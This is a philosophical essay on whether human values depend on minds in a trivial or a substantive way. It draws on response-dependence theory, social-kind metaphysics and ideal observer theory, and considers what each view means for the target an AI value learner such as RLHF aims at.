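# Whether human values depend on minds in a trivial or a substantive way, and what follows for value learning

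## What it means to say that values depend on minds

Human values depend on minds at least in the sense that a universe without creatures that could want, feel or judge anything would contain no human values. Hardly anyone disputes this, but people disagree about how much it tells us. The claim may be trivial, like saying that tigers depend on there being tigers. Or it may mean something much stronger, that someone's responses or point of view settle what counts as valuable, so that a change in the responses would change the values. The question belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral and evaluative claims are about and what, if anything, makes them true. It also matters in practice, because AI researchers want to build systems that work out what to pursue from evidence about people. Which reading is correct partly determines whether such a system can get the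 answer wrong, and what it would be wrong about.

### Three things called "values"

Some of the trouble comes from the word "values", which has several meanings. A person's values may be whatever she actually wants, cares about or approves of, which is a matter for psychology. The word may also refer to what is good for her, meaning what would make her life go better. And people who speak of "human values" often mean what is good or right, full stop.

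What a person wants, what is good for her and what is right are easy to confuse because they usually coincide. But suppose a woman comes home exhausted and learns that a friend is ill in bed with nothing to eat. She has looked forward all day to a new video game and, left to herself, will play it until two in the morning. The best thing for her would be to go straight to sleep. The right thing to do, if nobody else can help, is to buy groceries and leave them at the friend's door. The game, the sleep and the groceries are each a possible answer to what matters most this evening.

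The groceries example comes from a comment on *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth proposed that people can find out what they value by imagining things and noticing which ones feel "yummy". He contrasted this with "Goodness", the messages that parents, teachers and books pass on about what one should value. The commenter objected that they had considered and endorsed helping sick friends as a value, although the shopping trip itself just felt annoying. On this view, "What do you value?" is roughly a question about desire, and "What are your values?" a question about principles. That seems right, and it means that even the psychological sense includes both wanting and endorsing, which can conflict. The tired woman may sincerely endorse the errand and still reach for the controller. Her wanting and her endorsing are both facts about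 her mind, and both are distinct from the fact, if there is one, that she ought to go.

Another commenter, Wei Dai, raised that last gap with the example of a sadist who enjoys torturing animals and whose whole society has taught him that it is wrong. He asked whether Wentworth's account gives the sadist any reason to stop, except where stopping serves his own ends. Wentworth mentioned practical reasons, such as wanting to keep one's friends, and otherwise accepted that it does not. In a world where nearly all humans enjoyed such torture, he wrote, those humans should torture animals according to their own values. Whether there is also a "should" that is not relative to their own values is a long-standing question in this area.

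### What a value learner has to get right

Value learning means having an AI system infer what it should pursue from evidence about people, instead of giving it a fixed goal. Suppose a household assistant tries to learn what the tired woman wants by watching her choose. It starts with two equally likely hypotheses: the game is worth one unit more to her than an errand for a friend, or one unit less. It also needs a model of how her values affect her choices. In a common one, the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that she picks A over B are e^(r(A) − r(B)), where r is what each option is worth to her. A difference of one unit gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, so she picks the option she values more about 73% of the time and picks the other by mistake the rest of the time. She chooses the game on two evenings. Each choice multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by about 2.7, so the assistant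 ends up 88% confident that she values the game more. Chatbot developers use much the same arithmetic in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a model learns scores that predict their picks, and further training pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers.

The calculation that makes the assistant 88% confident does not specify its *target*, which is whatever a value learner has to get right. If the target is the woman's present preferences, two evenings of gaming are reasonable evidence. If it is what is good for her, they are evidence only to the extent that she chooses well when exhausted. If it is what is right, her choices may be almost no evidence without a further assumption that connects what people choose with what they ought to choose. Other targets fall in between, such as the idealised preferences she would have if she were better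 informed, more consistent or more reflective. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* describes as the long-standing proposal for defining "human values", applies that idea to humanity as a whole.

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives reasons to doubt that a person's present preferences are an easy target for value learning. A drug addict may desire a drug and also desire not to desire it. In a test called "Less Is More", children see a tray of five treats and a tray of two, and they know they will get the tray they do *not* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five anyway. An observer who modelled only their choices and the results would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. The paper also cites evidence that wanting and liking depend on distinct neural processes, so an intervention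 can suppress one without affecting the other. A system meant to learn what a person values therefore still needs a criterion for which part of that person's psychology counts.

Published work on alignment rarely settles these questions. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that most leave values undefined and use preferences in their place. Their first draft of the annotation questions assumed that the papers would engage with human values, but so few did that they had to add a question about it. The sample grew out of four well-known papers on training with human feedback, which probably explains some of the focus on preferences but less easily explains the missing definitions.

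The substitution causes problems. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that RLHF treats a deep moral commitment and a passing taste as the same kind of signal. *Positive Alignment* (2026) gives the example of users who prefer flattery to truth, whose well-being may suffer if that preference is satisfied. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) rejects aggregated human preferences as a target, on the grounds that even coherent preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction. That argument makes sense only if preferences can be judged by a standard other than themselves.

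### The 2025 dispute over the phrase "human values"

In mid-November 2025, about two weeks after Wentworth's essay, the post *Don't use the phrase "human values"* argued that writers on AI should drop the expression because it blurs human preferences with what the writer thinks is morally good. The post also objected that readers can't tell whether "human" refers to the writer, most people, certain people, or people as they will be after reflection. It added that the phrase lets writers assume things without argument, such as that everyone would converge on the same values given enough time and information. It recommended that writers who mean preferences say whose and under what conditions, and that writers who mean moral goodness say "moral goodness".

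Wentworth replied that he keeps the term ambiguous on purpose. If he names a specific target, he wrote, newcomers argue about which principles an AI should follow, because everybody feels qualified to do so, and neglect the harder technical problem of how to point a mind at any target at all. A vague term lets readers fill in what they like and move on. Someone objected that readers will not know he intends this, and that "alignment target" or "developer's goal" would serve as well. He largely agreed, but said he sometimes also uses "human values" as a placeholder for a feature of human minds that he cannot yet describe, and that is not preference, utility, morality or goals as people usually define them.

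The second use is easier to defend. People can talk usefully about a thing before they know its nature, by pointing at samples and meaning "whatever these are". But a placeholder must stand for a single thing, and here the two sides are closer than they sound, since Wentworth had just insisted in the essay that what people value and what is good are not the same. Other commenters doubted that the proposed substitutes are any clearer. One asked whether a person's "preference" is to go to the store, to eat the food she expects to find there, or something further upstream. So changing the word does not remove the ambiguity. That ambiguity matters for the claim that values depend on minds, which is obvious for what people value and fiercely contested for what is right.

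### Why "mind-dependent" is too coarse

Here, "mind-dependent" means that something would be absent or different if some minds had been absent or different. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, Richard Joyce considers the term too coarse-grained for serious work, and his examples support this view.

Cars would not exist if nobody had designed and built them. Joyce argued in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that present-day global warming would not be happening either if humanity had preferred bicycles and solar electricity. Both are mind-dependent by the definition just given, yet it would be silly to call global warming "just subjective". The dependence is causal, in that minds started the warming and could perhaps reverse it, but only through engines, furnaces and the atmosphere. If everyone came to believe tomorrow that the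 warming had stopped, it would still continue.

In the same entry, Joyce compares a gold nugget with a thousand-dollar bill of equal value. If everyone (not just one person) decided that the nugget was worth twice as much as the bill, their values would no longer be equal, and arguably the change would be immediate, with no chain of physical events causing it. If everyone died, the nugget would still be gold and the bill would still be paper, but they would no longer be worth the same. A diamond's price also depends on people's attitudes in this way, but its being carbon does not. Dependence of this kind is *sustaining*, meaning that human attitudes maintain the fact from moment to moment and perhaps constitute it. Joyce concedes that the exact nature of the relation remains obscure, but the contrast with global warming is clear enough to use.

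Happiness is a state of mind, so it depends on minds in a different way from things that merely have mental causes or that persist because people agree that they do. Classical utilitarianism identifies moral goodness with happiness, which makes goodness depend on minds without letting anyone decide what is good. Joyce finds it difficult to think of any serious theory on which moral truths exist and don't depend on mental activity in any way. If any dependence on minds made morality non-objective, almost no one would count as an objectivist about morality.

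Both parts of the term "mind-dependent" are ambiguous. "Mind" can mean only mental activity, or it can also include languages, conventions and institutions. "Dependent" can mean several things too, which Joyce illustrates with different ways to tie goodness to the approval of one person, Mary. A thing might be good if and only if Mary approves of it, in which case her actual attitude determines whether it is good. It might be good if and only if she *would* approve of it in certain circumstances, which could be true even of things she never thinks about. Response-dependent theories of value follow this pattern. Or it might be good if and only if it *merits* her approval. It is then no longer obvious that Mary's attitudes determine what is good, because she may approve of things that do not merit it.

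In everyday talk, calling something subjective can also mean that it depends on a point of view. The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta gives the examples of salt and pepper on a table, where which one is on the right depends on where one sits, and of asparagus, which is tasty to one person and disgusting to another. Whether a figure is a square does not vary in this way. Taste depends on a taster's responses, but left and right can be defined relative to a camera on the chair as well as to a person sitting there. So a fact can vary with point of view without depending on anyone's attitudes.

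### Realism, objectivity and relativism

Moral realism comes in a weaker and a stronger form. *Minimal* moral realism holds that moral judgements aim at truth and that some of them are true. It rules out noncognitivism, the view that moral judgements do not aim at truth. A. J. Ayer, for example, held that saying "Stealing money is wrong" amounts to saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. Minimal realism also rules out error theory, which holds that moral judgements aim at truth but are never true, because the world contains nothing of the kind they describe. Atheists take the same view of claims about God. *Robust* moral realism adds that the moral facts are objective. Its defenders usually mean that these facts are stance-independent, or true whatever anyone's actual or hypothetical attitudes are. Someone who thinks that wrongness depends on people's attitudes, as the price of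 a diamond does, is a minimal realist but not a robust one. Such a person can still claim moral knowledge, just as people can know what a diamond costs.

People often run this together with the question whether morality is the same for everyone. Absolutism is the view that moral claims are true or false without reference to any particular person or group, and relativism is the view that they need such a reference. Joyce's example is someone who believes that different duties bind different castes and who, when asked why, answers that the universe is objectively like that. This person is a relativist and an objectivist. Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory of 1952 goes the other way. It ties the moral status of an act to the response of a hypothetical observer who is fully informed, disinterested and dispassionate. There is one verdict for everybody, but a response settles it. (Firth called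 his theory objectivist, because it does not require the observer to exist.)

| | The same for everyone (absolute) | Varies by person or group (relative) |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent of attitudes (objective)** | Stealing is wrong for all, whatever anyone thinks of it | Each caste has its own duties, whatever anyone thinks of them |
| **Settled by attitudes (non-objective)** | An act is wrong for all if an ideal observer would disapprove | An act is wrong for a person if that person, fully informed, would disapprove |

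Several psychological studies set out to measure whether ordinary people believe in objective morality, but Joyce argues that many of them seem to have measured belief in absolute morality instead. The two are easy to confuse because some philosophers use "objective" to mean invariant across standpoints. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, develops an account of objectivity in this sense for anti-realists, who explain morality's objective features in terms of human attitudes. A value learner therefore cannot conclude that attitudes determine what is valuable just because people's values differ, or that they don't just because people agree.

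On the trivial reading, values depend on minds only because they are themselves mental, as pain is. They would not exist without minds, but nobody's opinion or approval determines what they are.

On the substantive reading, someone's attitudes or responses determine whether a thing is valuable, much as agreement determines the price of gold. If those attitudes had been different, different things would have been valuable, even if nothing else had changed.

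## Kinds that depend on minds only because their members are mental

Beliefs, moods and pains would not exist without minds, yet hardly anyone concludes that psychologists have nothing to study. On these grounds, Sayre-McCord (1986) argued in *The Many Moral Realisms* that a general definition of realism cannot require independence from the mental. His own definition extends minimal realism from morality to any subject, so it requires only that the claims aim at truth and that some of them are true. Reports of pain easily meet both conditions, since "She has a headache" is true or false depending on the state of her mind, and people do have headaches.

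Sayre-McCord also sorted claims by whether people are part of what makes them true. Claims about electrons or mountains don't refer to people, while claims about what is legal refer to a society's practices. Claims about pain, belief and "personal value" refer to an individual's mind. He called these last claims subjectivist and insisted that one can be a realist about them too.

His category is too broad for the question about values, because it also includes R. B. Perry's theory that anything is valuable if someone takes an interest in it. A headache report is about a mental state, whereas on Perry's theory a collector's interest gives value to something else, such as a stamp. The claim that the collector wants the stamp describes him, and it depends on his mind only in the way that a headache report depends on the sufferer's. But if Perry is right, the collector's attitude also determines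 whether it is true that the stamp is valuable, which is a claim about the stamp.

So trivial dependence needs a narrower definition. A kind depends on minds trivially if it meets two conditions:

- Its members are mental states, or consist of them, so that none could exist without the minds they belong to.
- Given what those states are like, nobody's opinion about them makes any difference to whether they belong to the kind.

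In *Natural Kind Realism*, Chakravartty (2022) takes realism about kinds to require that the kinds exist independently of being thought to exist, which is close to the second condition. For example, a headache is still a headache even if a doctor dismisses it as imaginary.

### Naming a thing before knowing what it is

If opinions don't determine what belongs to a kind, everybody could be wrong about what its members have in common. In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained how people can still talk about such a kind. People used words for water for thousands of years before anyone had heard of hydrogen or oxygen. On Kripke and Putnam's account, they had attached these words to samples, such as the stuff in a river or a well, and meant whatever is the same stuff as that. Chemists later found out that the stuff is H₂O, so a clear, drinkable liquid with some other composition would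 not be water.

"Tiger" works the same way. Stripes and four legs help people find tigers but do not define them, since a reptile could look exactly like a tiger without being one, and a tiger could be born with three legs. Kinds like these are *instance-defined*, meaning that speakers pick them out by pointing at samples and leave investigators to discover their nature.

In *Realism and Human Kinds*, Thomasson (2003) says that a kind has *natural boundaries* if it is possible that nobody knows any of the conditions that determine its nature, and possible that whatever people believe about its nature is massively wrong. Most kinds with natural boundaries could also exist in a world without minds, but she gives mental states as an exception. Pain cannot exist without minds. But if what makes a state a pain is its pattern of causes and effects, as many philosophers think, then everyone could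 be mistaken about that pattern. A kind depends on minds trivially when it cannot exist without them but still has natural boundaries.

"Human values" could be an instance-defined kind. Someone might point to a parent's concern for a child, the tired woman's sympathy for her sick friend and a carpenter's refusal to cut corners, and mean "whatever these states of people are". This is the best argument for Wentworth's use of the phrase as a placeholder, because every current theory of values could be wrong and still be about human values. The people who pointed to the samples might also be surprised by what they turn out to be. According to Mallon's *Structurally-Constituted Human Kinds* (2020), some social constructionists use the same account of reference for kinds of people, to explain how speakers can refer to a kind without realising how far it depends on society.

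Pointing alone doesn't settle which kind a speaker means, though, because someone who points at a lion is also pointing at a mammal, a predator and a patch of yellow fur. Philosophers call this the *qua* problem, from the Latin for "as". The usual remedy, which Thomasson mentions, is that the speaker needs at least a rough idea of the kind, such as "the same species as this". That idea is easy to supply for animals, but for values it is hard to say what should replace "species". The woman's sympathy is a desire, something she endorses, a habit and a pattern of brain activity, and each description would group it with different things. Her craving to play until two in the morning belongs with it if the kind is desires, but perhaps not if the kind is things she endorses.

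The samples might turn out to be of more than one kind, just as jade turned out to be two different minerals. Nobody has yet shown that the things people call values have enough in common to form a single kind. It is also an open question whether different minds would sort the samples the same way, and it is even more disputed whether "good" works like "water".

### Pain, recessions, money and prime ministers

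Two tests help distinguish trivial from substantive dependence on minds. If the dependence is trivial, the kind would vanish if the minds of its members, or of the people who take part in them, vanished. But nothing would join or leave the kind if onlookers changed their opinions while the members stayed exactly the same. Pain is the model case. There would be no pain without minds to feel it, but a toothache is still a pain even if onlookers doubt that it is.

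Recessions give the same answers. A recession consists of people buying less, hiring less and laying off staff, so it needs people with minds. But an economy can be in recession when nobody thinks it is, and even when nobody has the concept, as Khalidi (2015), in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, points out, following Thomasson. Racism is similar, since a society can be racist before anyone in it has a word for racism. Gloomy opinions can help to cause a recession, of course, but they do it by changing what people buy, and the question about onlookers holds that fixed. (A recession is not itself a mental state, so it fits the definition only if buying and hiring count as partly mental. They surely do, since nobody buys or hires without intending to.)

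Money, by contrast, depends on the minds of the people who use it, although a banknote has no mind itself. A bill is money because people accept a general rule about bills of that sort. A ten-dollar bill that drops from the printing press through a crack in the floorboards is therefore still a ten-dollar bill, even if nobody ever thinks about it. If people stopped accepting the rule, the bill would stop being money. In Thomasson's example, a society suddenly switches from cowry shells to gold, and the shells lose their status as money without changing in any other way.

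Being prime minister depends on opinion even more directly, because people must have attitudes towards both the office and the person who holds it. Pericles dominated Athenian politics for forty years, according to Plutarch, but Khalidi thinks we could call him prime minister only figuratively, since Athens had no such office. The holder's own mind matters less, since a prime minister who falls into a coma remains prime minister until someone with the authority to replace her does so.

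Like pain, a person's values seem to depend on minds only because they are mental. The tired woman's sympathy for her friend would vanish with her mind, but it would not change if all her colleagues decided tomorrow that she was selfish. In *Cognitive Kinds*, Khalidi (2023) uses the concept of a kumquat to distinguish dependence on a person's own responses from dependence on other people's interpretations. Whether he has that concept depends on his own responses, such as whether he can tell kumquats from loquats in a shop, and he calls this dependence trivial. Philosophers disagree about whether it also depends on how other people interpret him. The same doubt arises about values. If there is no fact about what the woman wants until someone interprets her behaviour, her values depend partly on onlookers.

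| | Would it vanish with the minds of its own members or participants? | Would membership change if only onlookers' opinions changed? | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pain** | Yes | No | Trivial |
| **Recession** | Yes | No | Trivial |
| **Money** | No, notes and shells have no minds | Yes, if people dropped the rule | Substantive |
| **Prime minister** | No, she could be in a coma | Yes | Substantive |
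| **A person's values** | Yes | No, unless interpreters help to settle them | Trivial, at first sight |

The answers are evidence about dependence but do not prove it. Mason (2020) points out in *Against Social Kind Anti-Realism* that two things can go together in every possible situation without each depending on the other. A dollar bill and the set whose only member is that bill always exist together, but the set depends on the bill and not the other way round. So someone who thinks opinions settle what is money has to explain how they do it, as well as show that the shells' status changes whenever opinions do. The general rule that people accept looks like a good candidate for the explanation.

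### Whether dependence on minds makes a kind less real

Philosophers who require real kinds to be independent of minds want to exclude figments such as unicorns and wizards. Khalidi thinks this requirement is the wrong way to exclude them. Taken literally, it also rules out polyethylene, dogs, and roentgenium, an element that chemists made in a laboratory.

One repair is to let minds *cause* a real kind to exist but not *constitute* it. That readmits polyethylene and dogs. But if minds constitute unicorns, they also constitute beliefs, pains and depressions, which would then be no more real than unicorns. Another repair is to readmit whatever *could* have existed without minds. Polyethylene could have formed with no chemist around, but depression could not exist without minds, so it is still excluded. Khalidi compares minds with life. Tigers, larvae and metabolism would not exist without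 life, and nobody thinks this makes them less objective. In *Cognitive Kinds* he drops the requirement of mind-independence and counts a kind as real if it is part of the causal structure of the world.

The argument works against both repairs, but it is less clear that it works against every version of the requirement. Chakravartty's version requires only that a thing exist independently of being thought to exist, so it counts pains as real but not unicorns. It has trouble with money, which Khalidi's criterion handles better because money plainly has effects in the world. A person's values look real by either standard, since they don't exist merely because someone thinks they do and they affect what the person does.

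Thomasson agrees that institutions exist, but she objects when philosophers treat their dependence on minds as an unimportant exception. If a society accepts that anything meeting certain conditions is money, then anything that meets them is money. The society cannot later discover that it was wrong, because its acceptance made this true, whereas chemists can be wrong about what makes something gold. Something similar holds for artefacts. A potter who flings wet clay over the walls has not made a cup, even if she wanted to. To make one, she needs a substantive idea of what a cup is.

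This protection from error covers only the conditions that people accept as sufficient, and they can be wrong about a great deal else. They may believe that God appointed their king when only their own acceptance keeps him on the throne. The protection also doesn't extend to outsiders. A foreigner who finds a pile of dollar bills has to investigate what they are, and can be wrong about all of it.

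Thomasson's contrast between makers and discoverers is more useful for thinking about values than the contrast between real and unreal. Pain and money are both real, but a group's acceptance guarantees the truth of what it accepts about money, not about pain.

In *Natural Kinds, Mind Independence, and Defeasibility*, Ereshefsky similarly proposes replacing the requirement that scientific classifications be independent of minds with the requirement that they be *defeasible*, meaning that evidence could show them to be wrong. For example, sociologists who study Black Americans as a social category connect racist beliefs with income, illness and mortality. The category depends on what people think, but evidence could show that any of these connections is wrong.

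Ereshefsky takes his contrasting case from Khalidi, who imagines a law that permanent residents must be able to swim a hundred metres underwater. Khalidi remarks that no sociologist would get a grant to investigate this link, since legislators decreed it. Many categories combine decreed connections with ones that have to be discovered. The Bank of Canada decides what a hundred-dollar bill is, but economists have to find out what share of the bills is in circulation. Ereshefsky therefore asks only that some of the connections be open to refutation. This requirement is not sufficient, because the chemical category of phlogiston met it and chemists refuted it.

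Claims about what someone values usually pass this test. The claim that a woman values loyalty connects what she says with what she gives up for her friends and what she feels guilty about, and any of those connections could turn out not to hold. But a careless definition can remove the risk of error. In the household assistant's model, the tired woman sometimes picks the option she values less, which makes sense only if her values are something other than her picks. If the developers had defined "what she values" as whatever she picks, none of her choices could have counted as a mistake. Like Khalidi's legislators, the developers would have been safe from error because they had laid down a rule instead of finding something out.

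### People who change to fit a description

The question about onlookers is easy to apply when the onlookers and the subject are different people, but harder when people respond to descriptions of themselves. In *Kinds of People*, the philosopher Ian Hacking (2006) describes a "looping effect", in which classifying people changes them, so that the classification no longer quite fits and has to change too. He calls such people "moving targets".

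Hacking's easiest example is multiple personality. Around 1970, after a few sensational cases, a small number of psychiatrists began to diagnose it, and more and more unhappy people then showed the symptoms. At first a patient had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and this in turn became part of the standard picture of the disorder. In 1986 Hacking wrote confidently that there would never be bars for "splits" in the way that there are gay bars, but in 1991 he went to one. He holds that multiple personality was not a way to be a person, to experience oneself and live in society, in 1955, but had become one by 1985. Laimann (2020) notes in *Capricious Kinds* that quarks, by contrast, do not change in response to how physicists classify them.

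Hacking does not discuss values, but the same process could easily affect them. Suppose a man has never much liked meat, eggs or milk. His friends start calling him a vegan and cook separate dishes for him. He takes to the word and reads about dairy farming, and a year later he objects to wool and honey, which he had never thought about. His friends then revise their idea of him, and perhaps of vegans. This closely follows the sequence that Khalidi (2010), in *Interactive Kinds*, draws from the case of multiple personality. People introduce a label and treat someone accordingly, he comes to identify with it and acquires new features, and the others change what they associate with the label.

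The man's description of himself changed what he values, but it does not follow that it *settles* what he values. The change took a year of reading and dinners, so it is more like human choices warming the planet than like agreement fixing the price of gold. Tsou (2025) describes looping as a causal feedback loop, and Mason likewise counts kinds that loop as dependent on minds only causally. If the man learned that he had misunderstood the word "vegan" and stopped using it, he would still object to wool.

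The label could also have had no effect. Another man might call himself a vegan for years and still eat cheese at night without guilt. Describing himself as someone who cares about animals would not make him care about them. People can even react against a label. Khalidi gives the example of people who reject the classification "child abuser" and change their behaviour so that it no longer applies.

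In a passage that Khalidi quotes, Hacking suggested that efforts to study child abuse, and to intervene in it, may change the concept so much that there is "no stable object" left to know about. That is a problem for anyone who wants findings that last. But something that changes over time can still have a definite state at a given moment. The man's attitude to wool in January differs from his attitude in December, and an observer could be wrong about either.

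How much people's values change is an empirical question. *Hacking on the looping effects of psychiatric classifications* disputes the claim that looping makes the people whom scientists classify into moving targets. Its examples include schizophrenia and depression, which it treats as kinds that researchers can identify by a law-like biological regularity. Such a regularity probably underlies a parent's attachment to a child but not a commitment to veganism. By 2006 Hacking himself had rejected the idea that "interactive kinds" form a distinct class, so looping alone is no reason to put values in a separate category from pain.

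The problem is harder if self-description is part of valuing something and not only one of its causes. Some of a person's values are principles she endorses, and endorsing a principle may consist partly in thinking "this is what I stand for". Sayre-McCord mentions a possible view on which nobody is in pain unless she believes that she is. That seems doubtful, but the corresponding view of principles is more plausible. If it is right, we can't ask the question about onlookers when the onlooker is the subject, because the question requires changing the onlooker's opinions while leaving the subject's mind alone.

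On Thomasson's account of institutions, people cannot be wrong about the conditions they *accept* as making something money, but they can be wrong about whatever else they *believe* about money. Something similar applies when a man says "I am loyal to my friends". He may be reporting a fact about himself, in which case he can be wrong, and his friends may know better. Or he may be committing himself, as people do when they make a vow. A sincere commitment partly makes itself true, so he cannot be entirely wrong about having taken on loyalty. He can still be wrong about how deep it goes and whether it would survive a serious cost. Much of what people say about their values is probably a mixture of report and commitment, and the speaker may not know which is the larger part.

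So the dependence is not purely trivial for commitments, because the man's own attitude helps to settle whether loyalty is one of his values. Nobody else's attitude has this role. His colleagues may doubt his vow, but like the foreigner with the pile of dollar bills, they have to find out what is there. An AI system that learns from him is in the same position, at least until its descriptions of him begin to influence him as his friends' did. His vow settles only that he values loyalty, not that loyalty is worth valuing, unless being valuable also depends on how someone responds.

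## Values defined by how someone would respond

When a man vows to be loyal, his vow helps to make loyalty one of his values. On the substantive reading, someone's responses also settle whether loyalty is worth valuing. Philosophers have worked this idea out most exactly under the name of response-dependence, a term that Mark Johnston introduced in 1989 for concepts such as red, which seem to be tied to how things strike people. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce treats Johnston's definition as the standard one:

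*The concept F = the concept of the disposition to produce response R in subjects S under conditions C.*

The response has to involve mental activity. "Poisonous" does not qualify, since a berry's juice can poison someone who is unconscious, but "disgusting" does. Colour, funniness and moral goodness might fit the schema like this:

| Concept (F) | Response (R) | Subjects (S) | Conditions (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
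| **Red** | It looks red to them | People with normal eyesight | Daylight and a clear view |
| **Funny** | Amusement | People who understand the references | They hear the joke for the first time, in a reasonable mood |
| **Morally good** | Approval | An observer who knows all the facts and has no personal stake | Calm reflection |

A thing can have a disposition without ever showing it. A tomato in a closed fridge is red because it *would* look red if someone took it out, and a joke nobody has told can already be funny. Response-dependent values therefore differ from the price of gold, which depends on what people actually agree to. On this model, an act could be good even if everyone who had ever considered it disapproved, provided none of them had met the model's conditions.

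Johnston held that existing moral talk is mistaken, because it presents goodness as independent of anyone's responses and nothing is good in that way. He offered response-dependent concepts as substitutes for people's existing moral concepts, which he thought did not fit his schema. Whether the substitutes are acceptable depends on how close they come to what people already meant, so a critic can accept every detail of the schema and still object that the substitutes are about something else.

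### The perfect cat-spotter

Without some restriction, almost any concept would count as defined by how someone would respond. A cat, for example, is disposed to produce the response "It's a cat" in perfect cat-spotters under optimal cat-spotting conditions. Nobody needs to examine a cat to know this, because a "perfect cat-spotter" is just somebody who is always right about cats. But it hardly follows that cats depend on cat-spotters. Johnston therefore rules out any description of the response, the subjects or the conditions that amounts to "whatever it takes" to get the right answer.

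*Response-Dependence* (Yates 2008) shows what the ban achieves by comparing shapes with colours. Anyone who understands the words can see that a thing is square if and only if it would look square to people who can accurately identify shapes by sight, in conditions conducive to judging shape correctly. If we instead describe the people and conditions properly, as people with statistically normal eyesight who see the thing in good light and in plain view, the statement may still be true, but it takes experience to find out that normal people see squares as square. If we make the same replacement in the corresponding statement about red, anyone who understands "red" still seems able to know by reflection that it is true. This is some evidence that how a thing looks determines whether it is red but only reveals whether it is square.

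The same ban separates a substantive claim about goodness from an empty one. Robust moral realists, who think goodness doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, can accept that an act is good if and only if a perfect judge of goodness would approve of it, just as zoologists can accept the statement about cat-spotters. The claim becomes controversial only when someone describes the judge in other terms, such as well informed and impartial, and adds that an act is good if such a person would approve of it, *whatever that person turns out to approve of*.

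This emptiness differs from the trivial way in which pain depends on minds. Pain could not exist without minds, whereas cats could exist without anyone to spot them, but no one's verdict settles whether someone is in pain or whether something is a cat. The ban also matters when specifying a target for a value learner. A developer who tells an AI system to pursue "whatever a truly wise person would endorse" has said very little until she explains what wisdom is without mentioning good judgement about what to pursue.

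### Whether approval makes things good

Even a proper description of the judge leaves open why the judge approves of good things. In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that an act is pious if and only if the gods love it, but they disagree about why. Socrates thinks the gods love pious acts because they are pious, and Euthyphro thinks the acts are pious because the gods love them. We can ask the same question about sensible, well-informed people and the tired woman's errand for her sick friend. Do they approve of the errand because it is good, or is it good because they would approve of it? The statement that an act is good if and only if such people would approve of it is true either way, so it cannot answer the question.

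The philosopher Crispin Wright describes this as a question about the order of determination, and he devised a test for it, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* sets out step by step. A natural starting point is that a thing is red if and only if somebody would judge it to be red under good conditions. But suppose that a red chameleon is sitting in the dark on a green carpet. If someone turned on the light to judge its colour, it would turn green and she would judge it to be green, although it is red now. Wright avoids this by putting the conditions first: *if* the conditions are good, then the thing is red if and only if she judges that it is. He then requires four things before he will conclude that the judgements determine the colour:

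- Anyone who has the concept can know by reflection alone that the statement is true.
- The description of good conditions has real content and contains no "whatever it takes" clause.
- The description does not presuppose any facts about which things are red.
- No other explanation of why the statement meets these requirements is better than the hypothesis that the judgements determine which things are red.

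Wright thinks that colour passes this test, because good conditions for judging colour can be described without presupposing what colour anything is. They are roughly outdoor light at noon on a cloudy summer's day, away from shadows, with an attentive observer who has normal eyesight.

Shape fails the test for being defined by how observers would respond. A square tile can look like a trapezium from one side, so an observer has to view it from several positions, and the tile must not change shape as she walks round it. That requirement presupposes that the tile already has a shape. Wright considers using several observers at once, which might solve this problem. But when a shape's appearance conflicts with its measurements, we trust the measurements, and people can learn only from experience that the two usually agree.

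Pain meets every requirement except the one about explanations. Someone who has the concept of pain is in pain if and only if she judges that she is, and this seems knowable by reflection. Wright thinks the better explanation is that people are directly aware of their own pains and so do not get them wrong, rather than that their judgements create the pains. So even a perfect match between judgements and facts does not establish substantive dependence.

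Intentions are different. Wright holds that a woman's judgement that she intends to go shopping helps make it true that she has that intention, unless her behaviour gives evidence that she is deceiving herself. A vow of loyalty probably works similarly.

Wright's moral example is the judgement that Jones's remark was culpably insensitive. A good judge would look into Jones's motives and the consequences he could foresee, get the facts and the logic right, and pay full attention. But someone could do all this and still not care about other people's feelings, so Wright adds that the judge must be morally suitable, with the right principles or sentiments. This addition ruins the test because which principles are right is itself a moral question, so the description presupposes the kind of moral facts that the judge's verdicts were supposed to determine. It also comes close to a "whatever it takes"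 clause, because it is unclear how a judge with all the right principles and all the relevant facts could go wrong. Wright concludes that moral qualities resemble neither colours nor shapes in the relevant way.

His argument is convincing against theories that need a morally decent judge, but theories that describe the judge in non-moral terms could avoid it. These theories also work better if they define good acts by the judge's approval rather than by the judge's belief that the acts are good. If an act is good when someone would judge that it is good, then goodness appears in its own definition, and Yates points out that the judge seems to have nothing definite to judge until it is already settled whether the act is good. Using approval avoids this problem, as long as approving of something is more like wanting or welcoming it than like believing that it is good.

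Johnston raised another difficulty, the "missing-explanation argument". *Objectivity Disfigured* (1995) outlines it and applies it to Euthyphro's view of piety, among others. People say that they approve of an act because it is good, and this sounds like a real explanation. But if "good" just means "such that we would approve of it", they are only saying that they approve of the act because they are disposed to approve of it. Defenders of response-dependence can reply that dispositions do explain things, if not very deeply. "The vase broke because it was fragile" is informative because it rules out other explanations, such as that the vase was sturdy but someone hit it with a hammer. "She approved because it was good" could similarly mean that she approved because of the act and not because of a bribe. On this reading the sentence does explain her approval, although people who talk this way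 probably think they are saying more.

### Firth's ideal observer

Firth tried to describe an ideal observer without using any moral terms. This observer is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent, fully informed about non-ethical facts, able to picture all of those facts vividly, and otherwise normal. On his account, calling the errand good means that such an observer would approve of it. If the tired woman thinks that staying in with her game is just as good, she can be wrong, because she is not disinterested and may not be picturing her friend at all.

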